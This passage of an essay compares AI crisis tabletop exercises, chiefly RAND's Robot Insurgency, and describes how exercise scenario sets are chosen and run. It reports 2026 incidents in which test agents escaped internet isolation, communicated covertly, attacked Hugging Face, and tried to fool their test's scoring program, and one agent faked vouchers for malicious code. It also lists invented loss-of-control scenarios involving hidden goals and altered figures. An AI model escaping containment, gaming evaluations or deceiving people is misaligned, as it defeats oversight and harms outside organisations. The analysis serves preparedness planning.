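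Later exchanges have not resolved the matter. A forum reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that adoption is slow in dangerous fields and that AI is less reliable than its test scores suggest, but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using these points to play down AI's impact. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known opposing forecast, predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a middle position is hard to find because the two camps make different assumptions about how technology changes society. A designer could seat both camps at the same table, but would then have to state how widely people use AI in the scenario, or the players may spend the two hours arguing about it.

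### How the 2025 scenarios compare with summer 2026

A scenario set 12 to 18 months ahead soon becomes outdated. Its date passes, engineers repair the weaknesses it relied on, and governments change their policies. Players also learn from real events and bring that knowledge to the exercise. If RAND had applied its interval strictly to the runs that began in spring 2025, the crisis would have fallen between spring and autumn 2026. AI agents did attack outside organisations that summer, without anyone telling them to.

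In the larger incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models undergoing the company's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR looked mainly at a single week and did not check OpenAI's report, so the fuller account of causes and warning signs comes from OpenAI.

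The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller incident on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

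Robot Insurgency was largely right about the basic danger and the difficulty of finding the culprit. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly identified the intruder as a system of AI agents but could not name the model. The company, which had reported the attack to law enforcement, thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely available one, but both guesses were wrong. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, whereas confirmation takes a week in the scenario.

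Robot Insurgency depicts far more physical harm and a far wider spread than either real incident. It has 26 deaths, attacks on water and power, and agents throughout the world's networks. The Hugging Face agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. AISI has found no real-world harm from its incident, and it ended all the test runs within an hour of the alert. RAND chose a severe case on purpose, and two incidents in one summer do not rule out a worse one. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance stood in the agents' way. Still, in both incidents the organisation running the agents could end the runs. The players in Robot Insurgency had nobody who could do that, and a designer who removes that operator ought to explain how the agents kept running without one.

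The scenario's biggest omission was safety testing as a possible source of the incident. Its first briefing had players choose among China, terrorists, a rogue AI and other suspects, but the real agents came from safety testing at a company and at a government institute. A government could therefore be responsible for the incident as well as for the response. Players would also need different information first. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a psychological analysis of an AI that would not communicate, whereas OpenAI had extensive records of what its agents wrote as they worked. Those records showed a rather ordinary motive. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program scoring their test so that they could fool it. Some agents also refused to take part, which a briefing about one "rogue AI" would leave out.

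OpenAI also had warnings. It says that one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders handling a related security problem in July did not grasp the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Robot Insurgency starts after the attack, so its players never have to decide whether to stop work over an odd test report. That decision might be more useful to rehearse, since it comes while stopping is still easy.

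RAND's frozen setting also left out the defenders' AI. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. But when its staff first tried leading commercial models, safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* attributes the restriction to the Trump administration, which had made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of releasing the American models. Players would not have faced that problem under a rule that keeps politics as it was in 2025.

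The incidents also bear on the slow-diffusion objection. Nobody outside OpenAI had adopted the model that did most of the damage, so harm can come from development before any product exists. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting an agent to the internet is already a form of deployment, and that the damage stayed limited partly because of the ordinary precautions they recommend. Both points seem right. The lesson for designers is to write "who can use it" as a list that includes the developer's own test systems.

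A designer who reuses Robot Insurgency now has to change more than its date. Players who remember the Hugging Face incident may suspect an escaped test agent within minutes of the first briefing, which would spoil the puzzle and shorten the argument about China. To keep that argument, the designer could give players real evidence pointing to several culprits. Alternatively, the designer could reveal the agents at the start and spend both turns on how to stop them.

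## Choosing a set of scenarios

Even an updated Robot Insurgency would rehearse only one crisis, and that crisis will almost certainly not happen as written, because every detail would have to come true. If a scenario has five independent details and each is 70% likely, the chance that all five come true is about 17% (0.7 to the power of 5). A reader who finds every step believable may still think the whole story is likely.

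Planners can also anticipate the right type of crisis and still prepare badly. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The influenza plans had not allowed for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with Covid-19. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it prepared to shut down one company's data centre and then faced an agent with copies in 30 countries.

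Ranking scenarios by likelihood doesn't help much either. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. AI experts disagree about timing by orders of magnitude, so any ranking would depend heavily on which expert the designers asked. Designers therefore need to choose several scenarios.

### The National Planning Scenarios

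After the September 11 attacks, the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios for domestic emergencies. Twelve were terrorist attacks, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2005). They included anthrax, nerve agent, contaminated food, an improvised nuclear device and a cyberattack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The set omitted industrial accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster.

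The council left out disasters for which it thought the country already had well-tested responses, and those that would need only part of the response to a scenario already on the list. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security added that they had plenty of data on natural disasters but very little on terrorism. They focused on how bad an event would be because they could not say how likely it was.

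The choice mattered because the department used the scenarios to decide which response capabilities the country should have. It listed the tasks that each scenario would require, merged them into a list of more than 1,600, and derived the capabilities from about 300 that it considered critical. The scenarios were also meant to supply an exercise programme for testing those capabilities, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process*. An emphasis in the original 15 scenarios could therefore still influence a fire department's training years later.

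It is less clear how far this happened. Mengesha and colleagues say that the terrorism scenarios skewed the list of response capabilities, and some state and local officials told GAO at the time that there were too many terrorism scenarios. But GAO also found that the national preparedness goal consistently covered accidents and natural disasters. The count of 12 in 15 probably also overstates the bias. If a chlorine tank explodes, fire crews do much the same work whether the cause was a bomb or a faulty valve, although the cause matters more to investigators and anyone trying to prevent a second explosion.

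The department said in its defence that it wanted the smallest number of credible scenarios that would cover the full range of responses. That aim is sensible, but a list of 15 titles gives outsiders little way to check whether the department achieved it. US law now sets a similar aim. Under the provision reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §745*, planning scenarios should reflect the relative risk of all hazards.

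The set also became outdated. *National Planning Scenarios* acknowledged that it would need revision, but Mengesha and colleagues say the mid-2000s scenarios were still shaping the capability list long after the threats had changed.

### Sampling by rule

Mengesha and colleagues accept that any set of scenarios will have some bias, and they try to make the bias in their own set visible. They chose four classes of threat that the research literature treats as especially worrying: loss of control, power concentration (a person or group using AI to seize or entrench power), AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class, they picked three yes-or-no axes from a common list of six and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations.

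| Axis | Question | Classes that use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration | Is the AI in a few hands or many? | Loss of control, biological, cyber |
| Harm type | Is the harm tangible? | Loss of control |
| Recursive self-improvement | Has AI begun improving AI, with each generation helping to build the next? | Loss of control |
| Autonomy | Does the AI take the decisive action without a person's approval? | Power concentration, cyber |
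| Intent | Did somebody aim at this outcome? | Power concentration, biological, cyber |
| Legitimacy | Does the user have authority to use the AI for this purpose? | Power concentration, biological |

The paper does not include its scenarios. The eight below are invented to show what a complete class looks like, using loss of control as the example.

| Concentration | Harm | Self-improvement | Invented scenario |
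| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few hands | Tangible | No | A power company's control agent ignores orders to stand down, and a region loses electricity for three days |
| Few hands | Tangible | Yes | A laboratory's model, several generations into redesigning itself, takes over the automated chemical plant it was helping to run |
| Few hands | Intangible | No | A finance ministry finds that its forecasting agent has been altering figures for months |
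| Few hands | Intangible | Yes | A company discovers that the AI running its research has been passing a hidden goal to each new model |
| Many hands | Tangible | No | Delivery robots from a dozen manufacturers, all running the same agent, stop obeying commands and cause fatal accidents |
| Many hands | Tangible | Yes | Self-improved agents on rented computers in 30 countries halt ports faster than the operators can restart them |
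| Many hands | Intangible | No | Millions of personal assistants start nudging their users towards the same political opinions, and no developer knows why |
| Many hands | Intangible | Yes | Agents designed by earlier agents do so much government work that officials can no longer explain or reverse the decisions |

Robot Insurgency belongs in the fifth row, since its agents are everywhere, the harm is physical and the published summary doesn't mention self-improvement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to one company and took data, which puts that incident in the third row. A designer filling in the whole table in 2025 would have had to think about a failure inside a single organisation. But the table would not have led anyone to make that failure a safety test, because none of its axes covers where the AI came from.

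When several scenarios fit one combination, Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe. The full design would produce 32 scenarios, but the paper reports 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations seem to have no scenario.

### Rating responses against each scenario

Analysts read these scenarios rather than play them, and rate how useful various response capabilities would be in each one. Mengesha and colleagues define a response capability as an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "deployment", which means cutting off an AI that is already in use. Their register lists 65 such capabilities.

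For each pairing of a response capability and a scenario, the rater first decides whether the scenario creates a need for the capability. If it does, the rater scores the capability's effectiveness from 1 (no different from doing nothing) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis). The rater then judges whether the response would fail without the capability, scores the harm it would do to others from 1 to 3, and judges whether a competent government could improvise it in time.

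A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a response capability earns a point for every scenario in which

needed = yes, effectiveness ≥ 2, and harm to others ≤ 2

A stricter "decisive-only" rule requires an effectiveness of 3. Another rule counts only the most severe scenarios and only the response capabilities with no substitute. This rule would suit a government preparing for the worst case.

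In the pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, since coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario but rarely ends a crisis. Mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, which would be one of the 28, while cutting off a deployed AI was decisive in 32%, or nine, the highest share of any capability. If these rankings hold up, a government could start on both mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries without first agreeing about which future is likely or how much risk to accept.

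Loss of control looked hardest to handle without preparation. In some of its scenarios, 12 of the 13 response capabilities were rated indispensable, so a government missing any of those 12 would fail. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do some of the work.

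Mengesha and colleagues say they treat these pilot results as tentative, and readers should too. The same people assembled the scenarios and rated how governments would handle tasks that, in many cases, no government has ever tried. The results may partly reflect what a team worried about loss of control expects to happen in such a crisis.

Giving every class eight scenarios is also a choice. It gives each class a quarter of the votes under the no-regret rule, although nobody has shown that the four classes are equally likely or important. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this but say that weighting the scenarios would bring back the forecasting problem they were trying to avoid.

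Ratings on the axes varied about as much between scenarios in the same class as between classes. If a fuller study confirms this, an institute that runs one cyber, one biological and one rogue-AI exercise has covered a narrower range of scenarios than it seems to have.

### Where capability and its pace come in

The axes only partly cover AI capability. Autonomy appears in two classes, but it records whether a person approves the decisive action, and an organisation can require that approval even for a very capable system. Recursive self-improvement is closer to a measure of capability, since an AI that builds its successors must be good at research, but it appears only under loss of control. The biological class has neither axis, so two scenarios in which criminals misuse a model would fall in the same place even if one model gave slightly better advice than a textbook and the other outperformed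 every specialist. The rule of taking the more severe scenario probably favours the stronger model, but only implicitly.

Other groups have based their sets mainly on the pace of AI progress. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sorts five possible worlds by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in the two slow worlds, matches most people at most cognitive tasks in the two middle worlds, and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in the last, Take-Off. The office does not estimate how likely each world is, and it leaves out British government action so that departments can test their own policies.

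For the original set in 2023, the office also began with 32 combinations, made from five uncertainties with two extremes each. Its staff removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 update separates job losses from adoption, making six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5.

The two slow worlds, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, security measures contain most of the harm, while in Open Frontier almost anyone can get powerful models and attackers generally outpace defenders. A designer could set the same crisis in both to see how much the surrounding society matters. Take-Off has no such counterpart, and its AI systems have concealed goals. If players in that world demanded a shutdown, nobody could tell whether they were reacting to the AI's capability or to its concealed goals.

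These worlds also lack a crisis. They describe 2030 in general terms, and the office encourages policy teams to write more specific stories within them. Mengesha and colleagues checked their own scenarios against the five worlds and found that each could happen in at least two, though most could not happen in Slow Burn.

A Canadian exercise covered the pace of AI progress in the most detail. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security officials and AI researchers. The organisers described five paths to 2030 (stall, plateau, fast, accelerating and exponential). They combined these with two levels of human control and three possibilities for the leading developers (many, two rivals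 or one), which gave 30 combinations, and chose five of them.

Three of the five scenarios feature superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, and none is set at the level of AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme cases because governments neglect them, and skipped AGI because they expect superintelligence to follow it almost immediately. This set is as lopsided as the American one, but readers can see the reasons for it and dispute them.

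The organisers paired their less capable AI with good human control, partly because such systems seemed easier to control. That reason now looks weaker, because in summer 2026 agents well short of superintelligence got out of their test environments. The middle scenario, Precarious Precipice, mentions losing control of AI agents as a risk, but an exercise built on its main assumption would start with AI that is mostly under human control.

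*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, defines the pace of AI progress mainly by whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. This is one of nine yes-or-no factors, which the team narrowed down from 25. From the 512 possible combinations, the team removed those with pairs or triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent or unhelpful, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with a panel of 20 outside experts. The report presents five core scenarios, several with more than one ending, arranged by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. Each scenario also has a growth rate for the computing power behind the largest models, which starts at 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest.

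Preoccupations can return during pruning, even after a systematic start. The Centre for Future Generations dropped futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because it considered these futures unlikely. It also ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it believed governments would not escalate without it. An exercise designer who uses the five scenarios also adopts both judgements.

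RAND's set of futures, which is separate from its crisis exercises, gives pace the smallest role. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures that vary by whether a few centralised actors or many develop AGI, and by whether the result favours the United States. According to a summary reposted by Geopolitic.ro (2025), decentralised development strengthens China and other rivals in "Cold War 2", while centralised development leaves the United States ahead in "The New '90s". In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction. Sorting futures by who wins is useful for strategy but awkward for an exercise, because players are supposed to try to affect the result.

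### What a full set would cost

Adding three capability levels, perhaps taken from the British descriptions, would expand the 32 combinations to 96. Because self-improvement overlaps with capability, a designer could replace the self-improvement axis with the three levels under loss of control. That class would then have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 scenarios, and the other three classes would have 24 each, for a total of 84.

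Even the original 32 are expensive to play. With four runs of each scenario, two hours per run and 12 players, the sum is

32 × 4 × 2 × 12 = 3,072 player-hours

That is more than twice the roughly 1,400 that Girven counted for RAND's year of 52 runs. The 32 scenarios would need 128 runs, which would take about two and a half years at RAND's rate. The set of 96 would need 384 runs and 9,216 player-hours, and would take more than seven years. Scenarios set 12 to 18 months ahead would be out of date long before the players finished the list. These figures leave out the time of facilitators, notetakers and the people who write two briefings for every scenario.

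Designers can use a method from software testing to reduce the number of scenarios. They choose a small set in which every possible pair of settings appears at least once. For the cyber class with three capability levels, six scenarios are enough, while playing every combination would take 24.

| Capability level | Intent | Concentration | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Intended | Few hands | AI acts alone |
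| Low | Unintended | Many hands | A person approves |
| Middle | Intended | Many hands | A person approves |
| Middle | Unintended | Few hands | AI acts alone |
| High | Intended | Many hands | AI acts alone |
| High | Unintended | Few hands | A person approves |

Six scenarios in each of the four classes make 24 scenarios, which take 2,304 player-hours to run. Loss of control also needs six if it keeps its self-improvement axis, though a weak AI that improves itself may be hard to write convincingly. The variety of crises makes this set good for finding response capabilities that nobody had thought of. However, it is hard to tell from this set how AI capability affects the players' advice, because the two scenarios at each level differ from those at the other levels in several respects.

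A designer with that second question should instead choose one combination, write it at three capability levels and keep everything else as similar as possible. Four runs of each version would take 288 player-hours, about a fifth of what RAND used in its first year. The answer would apply only to that kind of crisis.

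## Releasing the facts in stages

In each scenario, players learn some facts in the first briefing and others only after they have given advice. RAND does this in a standard two-hour session. In Robot Insurgency, players do not learn who carried out the attack until the second half.

### The two-hour session

A Day After AGI session has 10 to 16 players, who do no preparation. The short format lets Smith and colleagues run a scenario with many different groups, but it leaves each player little time to speak. With no briefing and equal speaking time, 16 players would have seven and a half minutes each. Girven's totals for RAND's first year of exercises average 13 or 14 players a run, which would give each about nine minutes.

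Some other organisers allow far more time. CISA's *Secure Tomorrow Series Scenario Workshop Facilitator Guide* (2023), from the US cyber and infrastructure security agency, describes a two-day workshop. On the first afternoon, introductions and an icebreaker take 45 minutes each, and scenario groups meet for two and a quarter hours, which is longer than a complete RAND exercise.

Each of RAND's two turns opens with a briefing from a subject-matter expert, who presents intelligence reports and public information and answers questions. The briefing gives everyone the same facts quickly, so a Treasury official who knows little about AI can join in. It also makes the players depend on the expert's view of what the AI can do, since they have no time to seek a second opinion.

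In some sessions the players answer as themselves, but in all four runs of Robot Insurgency they played members of the Principals Committee. Someone playing the secretary of state, for example, speaks for the State Department's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary, so players don't need to study a part. Each player also has a reason to raise concerns that the others might miss. But players have no real department to consult, so a question about legal authority usually has to go unresolved.

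The facilitator then takes the group through its objectives, its options and their likely consequences. Because the fictional staffs provide courses of action, the players don't have to draft options themselves and can start arguing about trade-offs within minutes.

In turn 2 the expert returns with news. Smith and colleagues say that the crisis usually gets worse at this point, but sometimes just takes an unexpected direction. The European exercises about FlowGPT did the same. Shamir and colleagues write that in the second turn a rival model appeared that was just as capable, had few safeguards and was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it. Ministers who had planned to pressure FlowGPT's developer found that this no longer solved their problem.

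A reversal like this shows which facts the first advice depended on. It also keeps the discussion shallow, because a group has to abandon its plan at about the time it would have started deciding who should carry it out.

At the end of turn 2, the facilitator asks the players to evaluate their first response. This is hard to do fairly once they know who was responsible. A group that wrongly suspected China might have had good reasons to, in which case its advice was sensible but turned out badly. Before turn 2, a designer could ask each player to write down how likely each suspect seems. The group could then discuss separately whether it judged the evidence well and what it would have done with better evidence.

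### Turn 1: an attack without a culprit

RAND designed Robot Insurgency to study AI-enabled cyberattacks by a state together with loss of control over a powerful AI. Smith and colleagues considered the two risks related because a rogue AI would also act through computer networks, at least at first. An exercise can use the same opening for both risks if it doesn't reveal the culprit.

Besides the 26 deaths in Los Angeles, the players hear of disruption across the United States and, through an intelligence assessment, of similar attacks around the world. The designers ask them to consider who was responsible, how the country should respond and how it could prevent another attack.

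All four groups debated the likely culprit because their preferred response depended on it. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, but thought that responding to a rogue AI would require China's rapid cooperation. If terrorists were responsible, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for deep cooperation.

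They therefore looked for no-regret measures. Besides stronger cyberdefences, they suggested isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The small calculation below shows why a group in this position would turn to such measures. The scores are invented, doing nothing scores zero, and terrorists are left out for simplicity.

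| Response | If China did it | If a rogue AI did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobilise against China | +10 | −20 |
| Cooperate closely with China | −10 | +10 |
| Take only the no-regret measures | +4 | +4 |

If *p* is the probability that China did it, the expected scores are

mobilise: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

cooperate: −10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 20p

no-regret measures only: 4

Mobilising is best only if *p* is above 80%, and cooperating only if it is below 30%. Between those values, the group should take the no-regret measures and wait. At 50% those measures score 4, while a group that knew the culprit could score 10 either way, so finding out is worth 6 points.

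If the first briefing had named the culprit, learning the culprit's identity would have had no value in this calculation. The most prominent finding from Robot Insurgency, that the United States needs to attribute AI attacks quickly, is therefore partly a result of the designers' decision to withhold that fact. The players' belief that different suspects called for incompatible responses is more informative, because the designers did not determine how much the responses would differ. If the players had wanted the same response to every suspect, the missing fact would hardly have mattered.

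Players also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if the action was itself disruptive. In the calculation, if the risk of another attack lowers the no-regret score from 4 to −5, waiting is never the best choice, and the group should mobilise against China once *p* passes 60%. A designer who warns of more attacks in the first briefing may therefore get more hawkish advice without changing the evidence about who is responsible.

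All four groups asked whether the government could shut down robots, vehicles and control systems on a large scale, and doubted that it could. They were more interested in shutting down the riskiest ones, but did not know which those were. For infrastructure, they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which wasn't detailed enough to show what to disconnect first. They also expected their emergency measures to cause considerable social and economic damage and wanted estimates of how much.

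Players in the 1995 cyber exercises had similar doubts. Molander and colleagues found broad agreement that shutting down an entire infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some players questioned whether it was even possible in a crisis.

### Turn 2: agents that nobody controls

A week later in the story, the players learn about the uncontrolled agents, which are by now undermining economies, armed forces and society. Nobody knows the agents' motives.

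All four groups wanted to fight back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They also asked for rules of engagement, since no existing rules covered an independent opponent that existed mostly in computer networks.

After the reveal, every group said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and players wanted a back channel set up before any such crisis. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the situation. The reveal made the problem clearer, but a government following their advice would still have to cooperate with China and deter it at the same time.

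Two groups discussed how the public would react. In turn 1 they mostly wanted to prevent panic, but in turn 2 they also considered what people might do to protect themselves. Some players thought the government might need to encourage something like civil defence, perhaps including the destruction of dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement, but both wanted a playbook for public messaging.

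Some players in every run argued that defenders would need their own AI. They asked for a playbook for continuing AI research and development during a cyberattack. Such a playbook could easily conflict with the plans to isolate data centres, because the defenders' AI would need data centres to run.

Over the four runs, Smith and colleagues identified seven main response capabilities.

| Response capability | Purpose | Where it came up |
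| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems, together with their makers | Stop infected machines without stopping everything | All four runs |
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Find the owner, tell an accident from an attack, and design countermeasures | All four runs, for attribution |
| Flexible ways to deter other states | Prevent opportunistic aggression | Number of runs not given |
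| Means to counterattack a rogue AI | Contain or destroy the agents | All four runs, in turn 2 |
| Secure communications | Coordinate when ordinary networks are unreliable | One run, in turn 2 |
| Backup systems for finance, food, health care and other infrastructure | Restore services that can't easily be repaired | All four runs, in turn 2 |
| Back channel to China | Coordinate against a rogue AI | All four runs called for cooperation with China |

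The entry for secure communications shows why these counts should not be treated as votes. Every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments in turn 2, but players in only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the networks they would use for it. The request for secure communications may be among the most important in the table. It is also a good reason to run the exercise many times, since a fifth group might notice something the first four missed.

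Some entries also include the analysts' own reasoning. RAND's notetakers record both what players ask for and what the discussion implies they need. For example, when players wondered which machines the government could shut down, Smith and colleagues inferred that they needed to know what was deployed in the country and might also need shutdown switches and manual backups. The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence of what players wanted than an explicit request.

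### Working backwards from the crisis

Some sessions end with backcasting, in which the group starts from the bad outcome and asks what people could have done earlier to prevent it or limit the damage. This is RAND's optional version of the 1993 "Day Before" step.

Backcasting can change how players see an option such as a shutdown switch. Someone trying to stop a rogue AI would see the switch as an obviously missing tool, but someone deciding policy a year earlier would also have to consider that the government might require it in millions of cars and robots, where a hacker or a future government could misuse it. In two runs that included backcasting, players discussing such switches raised concerns about security and civil rights and questioned whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. With only two such runs, it is impossible to say whether backcasting prompted these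 concerns, but it at least gave players a reason to think about living with the switch when there was no emergency.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, an account of a separate backcasting workshop, suggests using historical cases to broaden players' imagination and keep their proposals realistic. It also recommends that future workshops start from scenarios written by the participants. People may explain more carefully how to avoid a future they find plausible. But if each group wrote its own scenario, each would be preventing a different crisis, and RAND would find it hard to compare the groups. Two hours would also hardly be enough to write a scenario, play it and work backwards from it.

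### Other ways to handle the missing fact

Smith and colleagues did not test their order of events against any other, so the comparisons that follow are based on reasoning about how the alternatives would probably work. No finding from the four runs directly supports them.

A designer could name the AI as the cause in the first briefing. The group would then have the whole session for containment, including details such as who calls the data centre owners and what happens if one refuses to disconnect. Players might still ask who built the agents, but they would spend much less time on China. This version would suit an agency that already has a procedure for attributing attacks and wants to rehearse the next step. It would reveal little about how officials behave when they wrongly suspect a rival state, which may be one of the most dangerous moments in a real crisis.

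The exercise could also leave the cause unresolved in both turns. This would be realistic, since a government may have to act for weeks on ambiguous evidence, and it would test the no-regret measures harder. If the attacks continued, the group would have to decide whether strengthening its defences was still enough. The look back would also be fairer, because players could judge their first decision only by what they knew at the time. The main risk is that they spend two hours arguing about who did it. The expert would also need a large, consistent set of clues, along with answers to questions about each one.

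In a third version, players receive good news in turn 2. For example, engineers might discover that a faulty software update caused the deaths and that the manufacturer has already withdrawn it. Players who had recommended mobilising against China would have to work out how to stand down, and those who had shut down hospitals' networks would have to restart them and explain the shutdown.

A relief turn corrects a bias in the usual script. When the second turn nearly always makes things worse, drastic action in turn 1 tends to look wiser in hindsight than caution, and experienced players may start recommending it because they expect the worst. A relief turn makes them consider the harm a false alarm can cause. However, it would probably produce fewer requests for new response capabilities, and some players might leave less worried than they should be.

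The designer can use more than one of these endings. Every group would get the same first briefing, then be randomly assigned RAND's turn 2, the unresolved ending or the relief ending. Researchers could still compare all the groups' first recommendations and also see how the ending affects what players think of their earlier advice. Naming the AI at once would need separate groups because it changes turn 1.

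### How the format narrows the answers

The list of options affects what players recommend and can also affect what researchers report as the players' ideas. Molander and colleagues included in their exercise a proposal for a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a basic set of systems, rules and incentives that would keep the country functioning during a severe cyberattack. The players liked it, although they weren't sure how to achieve it, and it became part of the report's recommendations. The idea may well have been good, but the players' approval is not evidence that they would have thought of it themselves or preferred it to a rival proposal.

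The same doubt applies to Robot Insurgency. In RAND's outline of turn 1, the government is already considering military options to deter or defeat the suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents. The players later asked for flexible deterrence options and targeted shutdowns. Smith and colleagues do not reproduce the courses of action, so readers can't tell how much the players added. By contrast, Millot and colleagues, the 1993 nuclear team, published a separate volume with everything needed to stage their exercises.

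Players do not always stay within the options they receive. The Pentagon asked the 1995 team to avoid American offensive cyber operations as far as possible, but the team found it hard to keep players off the subject. A list of options probably influences players more when they know little about the problem, and most people know very little about fighting a rogue AI.

Designers can instead ask the players to write the options. In the scenario for the Atlantic Council's *Cyber 9/12 Student Challenge* (2014), a competition run by a Washington think tank, a fictional White House memo reports a cyberattack on the financial sector. The president wants a range of responses before the markets open the next morning, and each team has to analyse the strengths and weaknesses of the ones it proposes. This is a better test of what players can think of, but if their options are weak, they could have little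 worth debating. In a two-hour session, a reasonable compromise might be to give everyone five minutes to write down one option before the facilitator hands out the staff's list.

The facilitator's questions can narrow the discussion in the same way. Millot and colleagues rejected a questionnaire partly because the answers would depend too much on the wording, and spoken questions have the same problem. Robot Insurgency asked every group to consider who was responsible, so it is unsurprising that every group discussed it. According to Smith and colleagues, the two groups that talked about the public's reaction chose to do so. Their interest is therefore a better sign of what they thought important, although the subject came up in only half the runs.

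CISA tells its lead facilitator to meet at least once with all the scenario facilitators and the people documenting the workshop, and to leave enough time for detailed questions about the scenarios. This should make the groups more comparable, but if the facilitators agree on leading questions, every group will hear them. Notetakers could mark whether each idea came up before or after the facilitator mentioned the subject, so that analysts can separate concerns players volunteered from those they only responded to.

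The time limit favours ideas that fit into a sentence. "Isolate the data centre" takes a few seconds to say, while explaining who has the legal power to do it and who compensates the owner could take the rest of the turn. The limit may also create some of the demand for playbooks, because a group with no time to design a shutdown can easily agree that somebody should write a plan for one. Smith and colleagues say that future groups might receive finished playbooks to criticise, which would let players spend their two hours on the details. But those playbooks would bring back the problem of the supplied list, because people asked to improve a plan may never question whether it is the right kind of plan.

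Smith and colleagues at RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between the four runs, to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible in an exploratory exercise, but the groups did not all respond to the same script. If an idea appeared only in the later runs, the cause could be the new players or the new wording. Publishing each version of the briefings and options with the results would let readers judge which explanation is more likely.

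## What players asked for in different scenarios

RAND has used its two-turn format for crises involving very different AI systems, so its published results roughly show how players' requests change as the AI becomes more capable. The table runs from AI close to what exists today to AI that nobody controls. This order is a judgement based on the scenarios' stories, and RAND has not ranked them this way.

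| Scenario | What the AI can do | Crisis | Runs | Players | Main requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlowGPT | Help criminals carry out cyberattacks at scale | Attacks spread, then a less restricted rival model appears | 3 | 15–20 per run | Agreed thresholds for a national crisis, independent evaluation of models, information from developers |
| Cyber Surprise | Find and repair software flaws at unprecedented speed | China shuts American spies out of its networks, then cyberattacks hit the US and Taiwan | 6 | Total not given | Better intelligence on AI systems, playbooks for infrastructure and the economy |
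| Viral Uplift | Generate new viruses | An accidental release causes a pandemic while others seek similar weapons | 10 | 119 | Disease surveillance and early warning |
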